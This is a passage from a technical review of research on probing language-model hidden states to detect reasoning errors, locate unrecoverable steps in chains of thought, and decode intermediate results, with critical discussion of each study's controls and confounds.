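W_correct = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The first direction averages the effect of acceptance over right and wrong answers, and the second averages the effect of correctness over accepted and rejected answers. The table shows how well each direction predicted its own label on conflict cases from the other subject.

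| Model | Verdict, maths to films | Verdict, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The verdict direction always scored above chance and the correctness direction always below it. Lu found the same on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains common misconceptions. Even within a single subject, the correctness direction scored above chance in only one of eight cases, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics.

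Scores below 0.5 look as though the models represent correctness backwards, but the definitions suggest a simpler explanation. Subtracting one from the other gives W_correct − W_verdict = μ_B − μ_C. Along the correctness direction, the average score of B minus that of C is therefore

|W_correct|² − W_correct · W_verdict

This is negative when the two directions overlap enough and the verdict has the larger effect. C then scores higher than B on the correctness direction because that direction contains part of the verdict direction. The hidden states could still contain correctness information outside that overlap, and a probe trained directly to separate B from C might find it. Lu notes that the study did not test non-linear probes or probes adapted to a particular task.

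Difficulty can't easily explain the results, because each question contributed one right and one wrong answer. Lu also residualised the scores on the answer's length and probability, and the verdict direction kept its advantage in all eight cases.

Yuan and colleagues report a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Their probe flagged many wrong traces to which the model had given a high confidence rating. But they compared traces across problems, so difficulty could explain the result. Repeating their analysis with pairs of attempts at the same problem, both rated highly by the model, would better test whether its internal states contain information about errors that its confidence ratings don't reflect.

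Lu's sample includes only questions on which the model gave mixed answers and firm verdicts, so it does not show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. If the pattern holds more widely, a probe would be least reliable on errors the model confidently accepts, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch. Lu examined only the end of a finished answer, and the model's verdict may have less influence at the step where a mistake first occurs.

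## Finding the step where a chain of thought goes wrong

A high error score for a finished trace gives a reviewer reason to distrust the answer but doesn't show where to look, and a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens on one hard problem. A reviewer usually wants to find the invalid step. Someone who plans to restart the model partway through needs the last point from which it could still succeed. As the notebook example showed, these can be different steps.

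### Final labels copied onto every step

Because final-answer labels are easy to obtain, researchers often train step-level detectors by giving every step in a trace the label of its final answer. If a trace of thirty steps ends in a wrong answer, all thirty are labeled wrong, including the valid ones before the mistake.

Suppose ten traces share the same first step and then diverge, and four of them end in the right answer. The probe receives the same hidden states ten times, four times with the label "right" and six times with the label "wrong". If it gives them a probability g of being right, its total loss is

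−4 log g − 6 log(1 − g)

which is lowest at g = 0.4. Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, copied labels lead to the expected outcome given the hidden states so far. If those states preserve everything in the text that bears on the outcome, this equals the *continuation value* V_t, which is the probability that a fresh continuation from the end of step t reaches a correct answer.

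A continuation value measures how often the model reaches the correct answer from a given step, not whether the step is valid. The invalid first step of the notebook trace has a value of 0.4 because the model often corrects it. A valid first step on an olympiad problem that the model solves one time in twenty has a value of about 0.05. A probe that predicted continuation values perfectly would therefore score the valid step lower than the invalid one.

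A sudden fall in the value is more informative than a low value, since it suggests that something went wrong at that step. But the value also falls when the model picks a valid method it can't carry through, and may barely change at an error the model nearly always corrects. Detecting invalid steps therefore seems to require labels for individual steps.

### A small probe against large readers

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on step labels and compared them with process reward models, which are separate language models that read the problem and the solution and score each step. The reward models they tested had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while the probes had fewer than 10 million.

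Each probe is a small transformer that takes its input from the frozen model. One version receives the hidden states of every token from all layers. Another receives the attention weights on the five preceding tokens and the model's scores for the most likely next tokens. The probe averages its internal vectors over the tokens in a step and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

For training, Ni and colleagues sampled three traces for each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, a collection of math problems with step-labeled solutions. A language model with access to the reference answer then judged every step, using DeepSeek-R1 in one version and the probed model itself in the other. Annotation cost about $200.

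The results use the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are invalid, and recall is the share of invalid steps that the detector flags. Random guessing scores roughly the proportion of steps that are invalid, so scores look low where errors are rare and aren't comparable with AUROC. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B without its long reasoning mode.

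| Detector | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet | Mathematics, average | Planning and general questions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Best uncertainty measure in each column | 0.257 | 0.122 | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 | 0.514 | 0.595 |
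| Probe on hidden states, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.534 | 0.650 | 0.281 | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| Probe on hidden states, own labels | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.264 | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The uncertainty measures use the probabilities of the model's tokens, agreement between several samples, or the model's own estimate of how likely a step is to be true. They do only a little better than guessing. The probes nearly match the two strongest reward models on mathematics and beat them on planning and general questions, although the probes' training data contained only mathematics.

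These are much stronger text baselines than word counts, but the comparison is still uneven. The reward models were trained on different data with different labelling rules, and some used labels from rollouts, which measure the chance of reaching the right answer more than whether a step is valid. The comparison lacks a text reader trained on the same 32,000 traces with the same labels. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, so a probe trained on its labels could have scored higher by learning its labelling patterns. That can't be the main explanation, because the probe trained on the probed model's own labels did slightly better overall. Ni and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human labels on 95% of steps from PRM800K and about 90% elsewhere.

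The scores also pool steps from all problems in a dataset, so a detector could again do well just by recognising hard problems, where invalid steps are more common. Comparing each invalid step only with valid steps from the same trace would rule this out.

An earlier version of the paper reports a form of conditional probing. Ni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to two scores for each step, one from a reward model and one from the probe on attention and token scores. Adding the probe improved the results of both strong reward models on all three mathematics datasets, by between 0.008 and 0.061. The probe therefore detects something that these reward models miss, even where they outperform it on their own. However, adding a second model that reads only the text might help as much.

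### Distance from correct reasoning

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, treat a trace as a path through hidden states and look for a jump at the first error. They average the last-layer states of each step's tokens into one vector. They count every step from the first error onwards as wrong because it builds on a mistake.

Their method has two parts, a *teacher* and a *student*. The teacher needs the step labels even when scoring a test trace, and works as follows:

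1. Average the vectors of the trace's correct steps, subtract that average from every step, and divide by the spread of the correct steps.
2. Project the results onto 16 directions in which erroneous steps stand out and correct steps vary little.
3. For each step, compute its position, how far it moved from the previous step, how sharply that movement changed, and whether it changed direction.
4. Give these features to a small neural network, which outputs the probability that the step is wrong.

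The directions in the second step are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

where μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of correct steps, μ₁ and C₁ are those of erroneous steps (mainly first errors), and α sets how strongly to avoid directions in which correct steps vary. Alvarez and Baheri describe the distance from correct reasoning as a transport cost, the cost of moving one distribution of points onto another. Since one of the distributions is a single step, the cost reduces to a weighted squared distance from the average correct step, plus a constant.

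The student is a recurrent network that reads the raw hidden states of the whole trace in both directions. It learns from the step labels and the teacher's scores, and needs no labels after training.

| Method | Step AUROC, ProcessBench | Step AUROC, PRM800K | First error found, ProcessBench | First error found, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910 | 0.985 | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 0.750 | 0.998 | 34.4% | 92.9% |
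| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 46.3% | 43.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.512 | 0.458 | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| Attention scores | 0.619 | 0.480 | 43.8% | 49.2% |

The baselines that don't use hidden states are entropy and perplexity, which come from the token probabilities, and LLM-Check, which uses attention. None of them uses the text or the step's position. Position matters because every step after the first error counts as wrong, so late steps count as wrong more often than early ones.

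On ProcessBench, the student found the first error less often than all three of these baselines, despite its higher AUROC. If the accuracy includes traces without errors, a detector that rarely flags anything gets most of those right, which might explain why the baselines scored higher.

The teacher's high scores are hard to interpret because its input depends on the labels. Suppose the labels were random, the step vectors were independent, and four steps in a trace were labeled correct. Each of those four contributes a quarter of the average, so it tends to lie closer to the average than a step left out. With a variance of 1 in each dimension, the expected squared distance per dimension is 0.75 for a step included in the average and 1.25 for one left out. In 16 independent dimensions, that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.84, even with random labels.

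Real steps are not independent, so the size of this leak is unknown. A suitable control would pick a random step in each trace, label that step and every later one as wrong, and rebuild the teacher from those labels.

When the teacher was trained on Qwen, Llama or Mistral and tested on any of the three, its AUROC stayed between 0.901 and 0.917. Alvarez and Baheri interpret this as evidence of a signal intrinsic to the geometry of errors. But the leak would occur in every model, so it could also produce this stability. The leak can't explain everything, because the teacher's AUROC on ProcessBench fell to 0.592 when it was trained only on the other datasets. Alvarez and Baheri also found that 83.9% of first errors, but only 41.1% of later steps, lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps. The leak by itself would affect both groups, though the projection gave first errors more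 weight.

The student did not transfer to other models or new datasets. Its AUROC was about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.334 and 0.585 on the others. That is unsurprising, since separately trained models need not use the same directions for the same information. Its failure on new datasets is more damaging. When PRM800K was left out of training, the student's AUROC on that dataset fell from 0.998 to 0.513, and it found only 9.7% of first errors.

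The student scored almost perfectly on step labels, which even experts often disagree about, and then fell to chance. This suggests that it learned some pattern in the dataset. For instance, if PRM800K's solutions tend to stop soon after the first error, a network that reads in both directions could find the error by its distance from the end.

Researchers can also compare a step with correct reasoning using only the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, sample several solutions to a problem and keep those with the right answer. In the simpler of their two methods, they measure how closely a step resembles the steps of each correct solution and average the results. A step with no counterpart gets a low score. Because all the solutions address the same problem, differences in difficulty between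 problems can't separate good steps from bad ones. But a valid step in an unusual solution would also get a low score, and the method can't be used on problems that the model never solves.

### The unrecoverable step

Subhnil and colleagues define the point of lost recovery by continuation values. They estimate V_t by the rollout rate, the fraction of rollouts from step t that reach a correct answer, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. The *best reachable value* at step t is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

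V*_t = max of V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

The unrecoverable step is the first at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. For a wrong trace of five steps with eight rollouts at each point, the rates might be:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout rate | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The unrecoverable step is step 4. Taking the maximum over later steps prevents a temporary dip from being mistaken for the unrecoverable step. If the rate had been 0 at step 2 but still 0.25 at step 3, the best reachable value at step 2 would have been 0.25, and step 4 would still have been the unrecoverable step. A simpler rule that takes the first step with the lowest rate would have given step 2. In the study's data, that rule agreed with the definition on only 15.4% of the relevant traces for the 4B model and 12.5% for the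 8B model.

With a threshold of 0.1, a step counts as recoverable if one of eight rollouts succeeds (a rate of 0.125), but not if only one of sixteen does (0.06).

The definition divides wrong traces into three types. In a *capability gap*, the best reachable value is already 0.1 or less at step 0, so no rollout point offers a realistic chance of success. A trace is *lost partway* if its unrecoverable step falls between the first step and the last, as in the table. In a *near miss*, the best reachable value stays above 0.1 to the end. If the last rate in the table had been 0.25, the trace would have been a near miss, and another attempt from its final step might well have succeeded.

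An operator would want to treat these types of failure differently. Resampling from almost any step could correct a near miss, but if a trace became unrecoverable partway through, resampling could correct it only from before the step where that happened. A capability gap probably needs a stronger model.

### What the correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues generated 144,000 traces with each of two Qwen3 models, on nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems. They cut the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran rollouts from about 60% of the steps. They examined the correctness probe that had narrowly beaten their text baseline. They counted a wrong trace as missed if, at the final step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

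| Type of wrong trace | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost partway | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The miss rates are high partly because of the 50% cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were right, so a calibrated probe starts from a high probability that a trace is right and needs strong evidence to go below 50%. The difference between the types is more informative. The probe was most likely to catch near misses, which are rare and the easiest to fix by trying again.

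The difference between traces lost partway and near misses could come from problem difficulty or trace length. With controls for both, as well as for answer position and the best reachable value at step 0, the difference was 12.5 points for the 8B model. For the 4B model it was 3.7 points, less than the 8 points that Subhnil and colleagues had required in advance.

The probe may be detecting how committed the model is to an answer. By the end of a trace lost partway, rollouts almost never reach the right answer, and the model may be committed to a wrong one. Some rollouts still succeed at the end of a near miss, so the model is presumably less committed there. This explanation would agree with Lu's finding that correctness probes tend to follow the model's own judgment, but nobody has tested it on these traces.

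A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the ranking of near misses and traces lost partway. Its training targets were rollout rates for wrong traces and final labels for right ones. For the 8B model, the original probe gave the trace lost partway a higher chance of being right in 76% of random pairs with a near miss, compared with 40% for the second probe. The training targets can explain the reversal, since a near miss has, by definition, a higher rollout rate at the last point tested. But the probes also differed in training schedule, step weighting, and whether they could use later steps, so the targets may not be the only cause.

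Because of this reversal, a statement such as "the model is internally more confident in traces it has lost partway" would describe one probe rather than the hidden states. Neither probe's scores show which order the model uses, or whether it uses one.

### A rule that guesses late

Finding the unrecoverable step was harder than detecting a wrong answer. The correctness probe's score barely changes at that step. For the 8B model, the predicted chance of success was 0.035 lower at the unrecoverable step than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. The 4B model showed no difference between the unrecoverable step and steps in a similar position.

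Unrecoverable steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through a trace. The *length rule* uses only this fact. For a trace with L steps, it predicts

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where the researcher chooses the fraction f on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 13 steps, the prediction is step 9. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the unrecoverable step.

Subhnil and colleagues compared the rule with three probes. The *pointer probe* takes a whole finished trace and is trained to pick out the unrecoverable step directly. The *value probe* is trained to predict the rollout rate at each step, and applying the definition to those predictions gives the unrecoverable step. The third probe is trained on final labels and picks the step where its estimate of success falls most. The table shows the average results with hidden states as the only input.

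| Probe | Model | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Value probe | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Largest fall, trained on final labels | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value probe | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs, all tested on the same 2,289 traces. Choosing the step where a final-label probe's output fell most, which is the obvious way to turn a correctness detector into an error locator, did worst. The value probe's estimates had a larger average error than predicting a rollout rate of zero everywhere.

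The pointer probe may still have learned something besides length, but any such signal is too weak to help a reviewer much. In about a third of the traces, only the probe or only the length rule was right, each about equally often. Averaging five pointer probes raised the hit rate to 2.6 points above the length rule, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. The same procedure with a different weighting in training gave a gain of 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

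Subhnil and colleagues also tried a simple distance score, which measures how far each step's hidden state lies from the states of correct traces of the same problem. Its AUROC for identifying the unrecoverable step was about 0.55, while a step's relative position scored between 0.63 and 0.74. This shows why Alvarez and Baheri's method needs a comparison with position, though it doesn't contradict their results, because they looked for invalid steps rather than unrecoverable ones.

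A probe that runs while the model is still writing faces another obstacle, because the best reachable value depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. After a step with a rollout rate of 0.25, one continuation might raise the rate to 0.6 and another might reduce it to zero. This can't explain the failure of the pointer probe, which reads finished traces.

### Searching with rollouts, and noise in the labels

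Rollouts can locate the step without a probe. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that tests every second step and then repeatedly halves the interval in which recovery is lost. For the 4B model, the search came within two steps of the reference in 80.4% of cases and used on average 6.6 of the tested points per trace. At four to eight rollouts per point, it would need roughly 26 to 53 extra continuations per trace.

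The 80.4% can't be compared with the probes' hit rates, because the search uses the same stored rollout rates that define the correct answer. It measures how much of the data the search can skip and doesn't show how well the search would agree with fresh rollouts.

New rollouts would often produce different labels. If the true chance of recovery at some step is 20%, eight independent rollouts all fail about 17% of the time, and four all fail about 41% of the time. Agreement with labels based on more rollouts was 0.75 with sixteen rollouts and 0.64 with eight. Of the traces lost partway in a second, smaller collection of rollouts for the 4B model, 815 also occurred in the main collection, where 84 of them had a different failure type. Even a perfect detector would therefore score well below 100%, though its maximum score is unknown.

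The length limits may also have affected the labels. The original traces could run to 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped after 4,096. A problem that the model can solve only in a longer rollout could therefore look like a capability gap.

The team intended to give the probes the hidden state from the end of each step, but a technical error made the software read it up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The team did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions. They consider label noise the more serious problem, and the tolerance of two steps probably absorbs part of the shift. But a state from the middle of a step can't reflect what the model writes at the end of it, so the experiments don't rule out better results from correctly placed readings. The experiments were also limited to traces from Qwen3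 models working on hard mathematics.

### Influence between steps

A trace can also fail because a correct intermediate result never reaches the step that needs it. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) mapped how strongly each step influences later ones. For every pair of tokens, they multiplied the attention weight from the later token to the earlier one by the gradient of the later token's loss with respect to that weight. The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would alter the probability of the token the model wrote. They took absolute values, averaged them over attention heads, and rescaled them so that each token's influences sum to one. They then calculated the influence of one step on another by averaging over all pairs of tokens with one token in each step.

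In three models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, wrong traces differed from right traces for the same prompts in two ways. In the early layers, influence in wrong traces came mostly from the current step and its neighbours, while the question and the first steps had little effect. In the late layers, influence from the reasoning faded faster than in right traces, and the final summary depended mainly on itself and the last few steps.

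These are average differences between right and wrong traces. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the maps can identify the step where a particular trace fails. An intervention based on the patterns improved accuracy, but they acknowledge that the link between the patterns and the errors is suggestive, not proven.

Step length could also produce part of the difference. Xu and colleagues measure how much a step relies on itself by averaging over all pairs of its tokens. If all the influence on a 10-token step comes from within it, the total is 10, spread over 100 pairs, which gives 0.1. The same calculation for a 100-token step gives 0.01. Wrong traces with shorter steps or a shorter summary would therefore score higher even if influence moved through them in the same way. Using the share of influence that comes from within each step, instead of the average per pair, would remove this effect.

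## Reading intermediate results between the layers

When a model writes "6 × 4 = 26", the mistake happens before "26" appears. The model computes what follows the equals sign in a single pass through its layers, and the trace doesn't record how. Some questions require several unwritten results. For example, to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" without writing out any reasoning, a model would normally have to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. Several research groups try to decode such intermediate results from the hidden states, which could show whether the model made a mistake and what it was.

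### Three ways to decode a value

The most direct method is to train a probe to predict the value instead of correctness. A probe for a digit, for example, can have one set of weights for each digit from 0 to 9 and pick the digit with the highest score. Such probes need labelled examples and can return only the kinds of values they were trained on.

The *logit lens* needs no training. A language model converts its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token by multiplying it by a matrix W_U, which has one column of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state h from an earlier layer:

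p = softmax(h · W_U)

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In a toy example, the state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens: "7" with weights (1, 0), "8" with (0.5, 1.5) and "9" with (0, 1). Their scores are 2, 2.5 and 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 33%, 55% and 12%, so the lens ranks "8" first.

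The logit lens uses the last layer's conversion to read predictions from earlier layers, which may represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this method fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes training a separate conversion for each layer.

*Patchscopes* (2024) presents a more flexible method of the same name, in which a model describes a hidden state in words. The researcher takes the state of one token at one layer and inserts it into a second run, replacing a placeholder's state. The prompt for the second run might list a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and end with the placeholder x. If the model continues with a description of Stevie Wonder, the researcher concludes that the inserted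 state represented him.

Natural-language descriptions of activations also need a text-only baseline. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used to evaluate these methods, the descriptions seemed to add nothing the describing model couldn't get from the input text alone.

### Two digits for one sum

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, decoded sums from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. The model added pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, and the probes used the hidden state at the equals sign. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so its next token was the hundreds digit, and the team predicted only that digit. This left out almost no errors, because the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 mistakes the model made in a run of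 319,972 sums.

Because the model gets about 99% of these sums right, Sun and colleagues built a set of 800 sums with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They trained each type of probe once to predict the digit the model wrote and once to predict the correct digit. In the last layers, the best probes were about 92% accurate on the written digit and over 90% accurate on the correct one. A probe that could decode only the written digit would have matched the correct digit about half the time, so the probes must have had some information about both.

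The type of probe mattered. A linear regression that output a single number did badly at every layer, but a logistic regression with separate weights for each digit did well. So did a *circular probe*, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and converts its angle into a digit, with 36 degrees per digit. Sun and colleagues had found that the states for different digits form a rough circle, so no single direction runs from low digits to high ones. If they had tried only the linear regression, they might have concluded that the layers did not contain the digits.

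Suppose a model is adding 468 and 357, which sum to 825. The probe for the written digit gives an angle of 250 degrees, and the probe for the correct digit gives 291 degrees. Dividing by 36 gives 6.9 and 8.1, which round to 7 and 8. Because the digits differ, the detector flags an error before the model has written anything. If both probes had returned 8, the detector would not have flagged an error.

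Sun and colleagues tested this rule with three types of probe. They also tested two circular probes trained together to predict errors, and a single MLP trained directly on whether the digit was right. Most of these detectors were over 90% accurate in the later layers, and the best reached 95.4%. The results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits, and for Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

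In ordinary use, where only about 1% of sums are wrong, most of the detector's alarms would be false. If it is 95% accurate on both right and wrong sums, then among 10,000 sums it would flag about 99 of the 104 wrong ones and about 495 right ones, so only about one flagged sum in six would be wrong.

The team's choice of sums may also have helped the detectors. The wrong answers came from the 1% of sums that the model fails, which are probably unusual in some way, for example because a carry decides the hundreds digit. The right answers came from all the rest. A detector could therefore do well by recognising tricky sums, without comparing two values. Even the pair of digit probes could benefit. If the state for a tricky sum shows two digits nearly tied, the probe for the correct digit could learn to pick the digit the model won't write, because most near-ties in this sample end in errors.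 Comparing wrong sums with right sums that involve the same carries would test for this, as would a baseline that receives only the two numbers.

Sun and colleagues then applied the method to reasoning traces. They took the GSM8K word problems that need only addition, inserted new three-digit numbers, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these traces were 80% to 90% accurate on a set of 685 steps, about half of them wrong. But the correct steps always came from the first equation of an error-free trace, while the wrong ones could come from anywhere, so these detectors may have learned to recognize a step's position instead of its correctness. Detectors trained only on isolated sums could not have learned this pattern, and they were still about 85% accurate on the traces.

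### Whether the probe does the addition

The hidden states also contain the two numbers being added, so a probe for the correct digit might extract those numbers and add them itself. Its success would then reveal nothing about the model's own calculation.

To test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to decode each digit of the two numbers at layer 5. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate, yet probes could not predict the correct sum well until much deeper layers. The team argues that if the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available.

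This makes it less likely that the probe does all the computation, but doesn't rule it out. A separate probe decoded each digit at layer 5, while addition requires combining several digits. With 560 training examples, an MLP might be unable to learn to combine them from an early layer but able to do so from a deeper one, where the model has arranged the numbers more conveniently or already has an approximate total. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

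A better control would ask the same probe for a result that takes just as much arithmetic but that the model has no reason to compute. Like a control task with random labels, this would measure what the probe can do by itself. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, ran an experiment that comes close. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) Their problems look like this:

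A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?

The model has to write out the steps, so it writes that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The steps don't use C, and the three worked examples in the prompt also leave out the unneeded variable. Kudo and colleagues trained linear probes on 10,000 such problems and tested them on 2,000 others that shared no expression, such as 2 + 3, with the training set. The table shows the probes' best accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B across all tokens and layers.

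| Value | While reading the problem | While writing the trace |
|---|---|---|
| B, needed | 47.7% | 100% |
| A, needed | 17.2% | 100% |
| C, not needed | 43.7% | 23.7% |

The figures of 100% include tokens after the model has written the value, where decoding it is easy. Accuracy while the model reads the problem is more informative. Right after "B = 2 + 3" in the problem, the hidden states should contain both numbers, but a linear probe could predict the sum only about half the time. When the model copied the same equation into its trace, accuracy rose above 90% a few tokens before the value appeared. The numbers and the type of probe were the same both times, so the probe can't have done the addition alone. This evidence covers only linear probes and single digits, and an MLP like the one Sun and colleagues used might do more of the addition itself.

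### When sub-answers appear in a written chain

Kudo and colleagues mainly wanted to know when a model works out its answer. If it does so while reading the problem, the written steps might be an explanation added afterwards. They tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems with two additions or subtractions. In every model, the probes passed 90% accuracy for each value only when the model reached the equation that states that value.

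They then used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with states from another. They replaced the states of one equation, four layers at a time, with those from a problem with different numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on the value the model wrote for B, but patching the copied equation in the trace changed that value. In some other model families, patching the problem statement had a weak effect.

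For tasks like these, a detector would have to use the hidden states around the equation, because the model has not yet computed the sub-answer when it starts writing. This is another reason to doubt that David's probe, which predicted the final label after four tokens, detected a particular miscalculation. However, the problems were artificial, and the models solved nearly all of them. A model may compute the answer to an easier question before it writes anything.

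Kudo and colleagues also examined cases in which Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B. The correct value had often been decodable at an earlier token, but they do not know why the model then wrote a different one. They give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how many errors a detector could catch this way.

### Missing and unused intermediate results

A model can get the question about the singer's mother wrong in at least three ways, even if it has stored both facts. It may identify Stevie Wonder while processing the song title but fail to pass this information to the last word, where it has to produce the answer. The information may reach the last word, but the model may not retrieve his mother's name. Or the model may retrieve her name but give another name a higher score. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in which the intermediate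 entity outweighs the correct answer, which in this example would mean answering "Stevie Wonder".

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which introduced this example, tested whether models use the singer's identity once they have recalled it. If they do, stronger recall of Stevie Wonder should make the model's completion more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Pan and colleagues summarise the results as showing that Llama 2 models reliably recall the intermediate entity but often fail to apply it.

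*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) looked for these failures with Patchscopes. It drew on a collection of 82,021 two-step questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. It used questions for which the model knew both facts and sorted them into three groups. In the first group, the model answered the combined question correctly. In the second, it failed, but it could answer other questions with the same intermediate entity and the same second step, such as the mother of the singer of a different Stevie Wonder song. In the third, it failed on all such questions.

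The table gives the share of questions for which Patchscopes found each item at any layer, with the labels adapted to the Stevie Wonder example.

| Model | Item and position | Right | Fails here only | Fails on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Singer, at the song title | 63.1% | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Singer, at the last word | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | "Mother", at the last word | 66.9% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
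| Llama-3-8B | Answer, at the last word | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Singer, at the song title | 71.2% | 74.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Singer, at the last word | 52.9% | 63.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Mother", at the last word | 75.8% | 75.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer, at the last word | 71.2% | 39.4% | 25.2% |

When a model failed on all related questions, the singer's identity rarely appeared at the last word. In Llama, it also appeared late, at layer 21 of 32 on average, compared with layer 13 when the answer was right. That may leave too few layers for the second step. Yao and colleagues call this a propagation failure. But in both models the singer's identity was also harder to find at the song title, so part of the problem seems to arise before that information has to move to the last word.

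When a model failed on only some related questions, information about the singer usually did reach the last word, but the answer often did not appear. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal. Qwen's detection rates don't show a weak signal, since Patchscopes found the singer more often in these failures than in the successes. In Llama, the word "mother" also appeared less often at the last word, so information about what to look up may have been lost.

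Experiments that changed the hidden states provide stronger evidence. Yao and colleagues replaced the intermediate entity at the last word, for example France with China in a question about a currency. The answer changed to match in 85% of cases for Llama and 97% for Qwen. For questions that failed everywhere, copying the state from the end of the first part to the last word usually worked best. For the other failures, feeding a token's later-layer state back into an earlier layer worked better. This difference supports the idea of two separate failures, but less conclusively than the paper claims.

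Patchscopes also often misses information that is present. In the "right" column, the model answered correctly, so its states at the last word must have contained at least the beginning of the answer. Patchscopes found it for only 56.5% of these questions in Llama and 71.2% in Qwen. The averages can still show differences between groups, but failing to find the singer on a particular question is weak evidence that the model made a mistake there.

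### Answers that appear before their premises

A detector could check whether intermediate results appear in the expected order, with the singer before his mother. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order often fails to hold even when the answer is right. For questions with two to four steps that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, they recorded the first layer at which Patchscopes found each entity. In many cases, the final answer appeared at an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity.

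| Steps | Questions with both entities decoded | Final answer first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% (31.5 to 43.3) |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% (38.9 to 53.1) |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% (61.0 to 77.4) |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers, guided by the whole question, and that attention in later layers selects the answer. On this view, a model can fail by recalling too little or by selecting the wrong item. The later entities in the chain were indeed harder to decode in the 1,294 questions that Llama got wrong despite having learned every separate fact than in the 1,214 it answered correctly.

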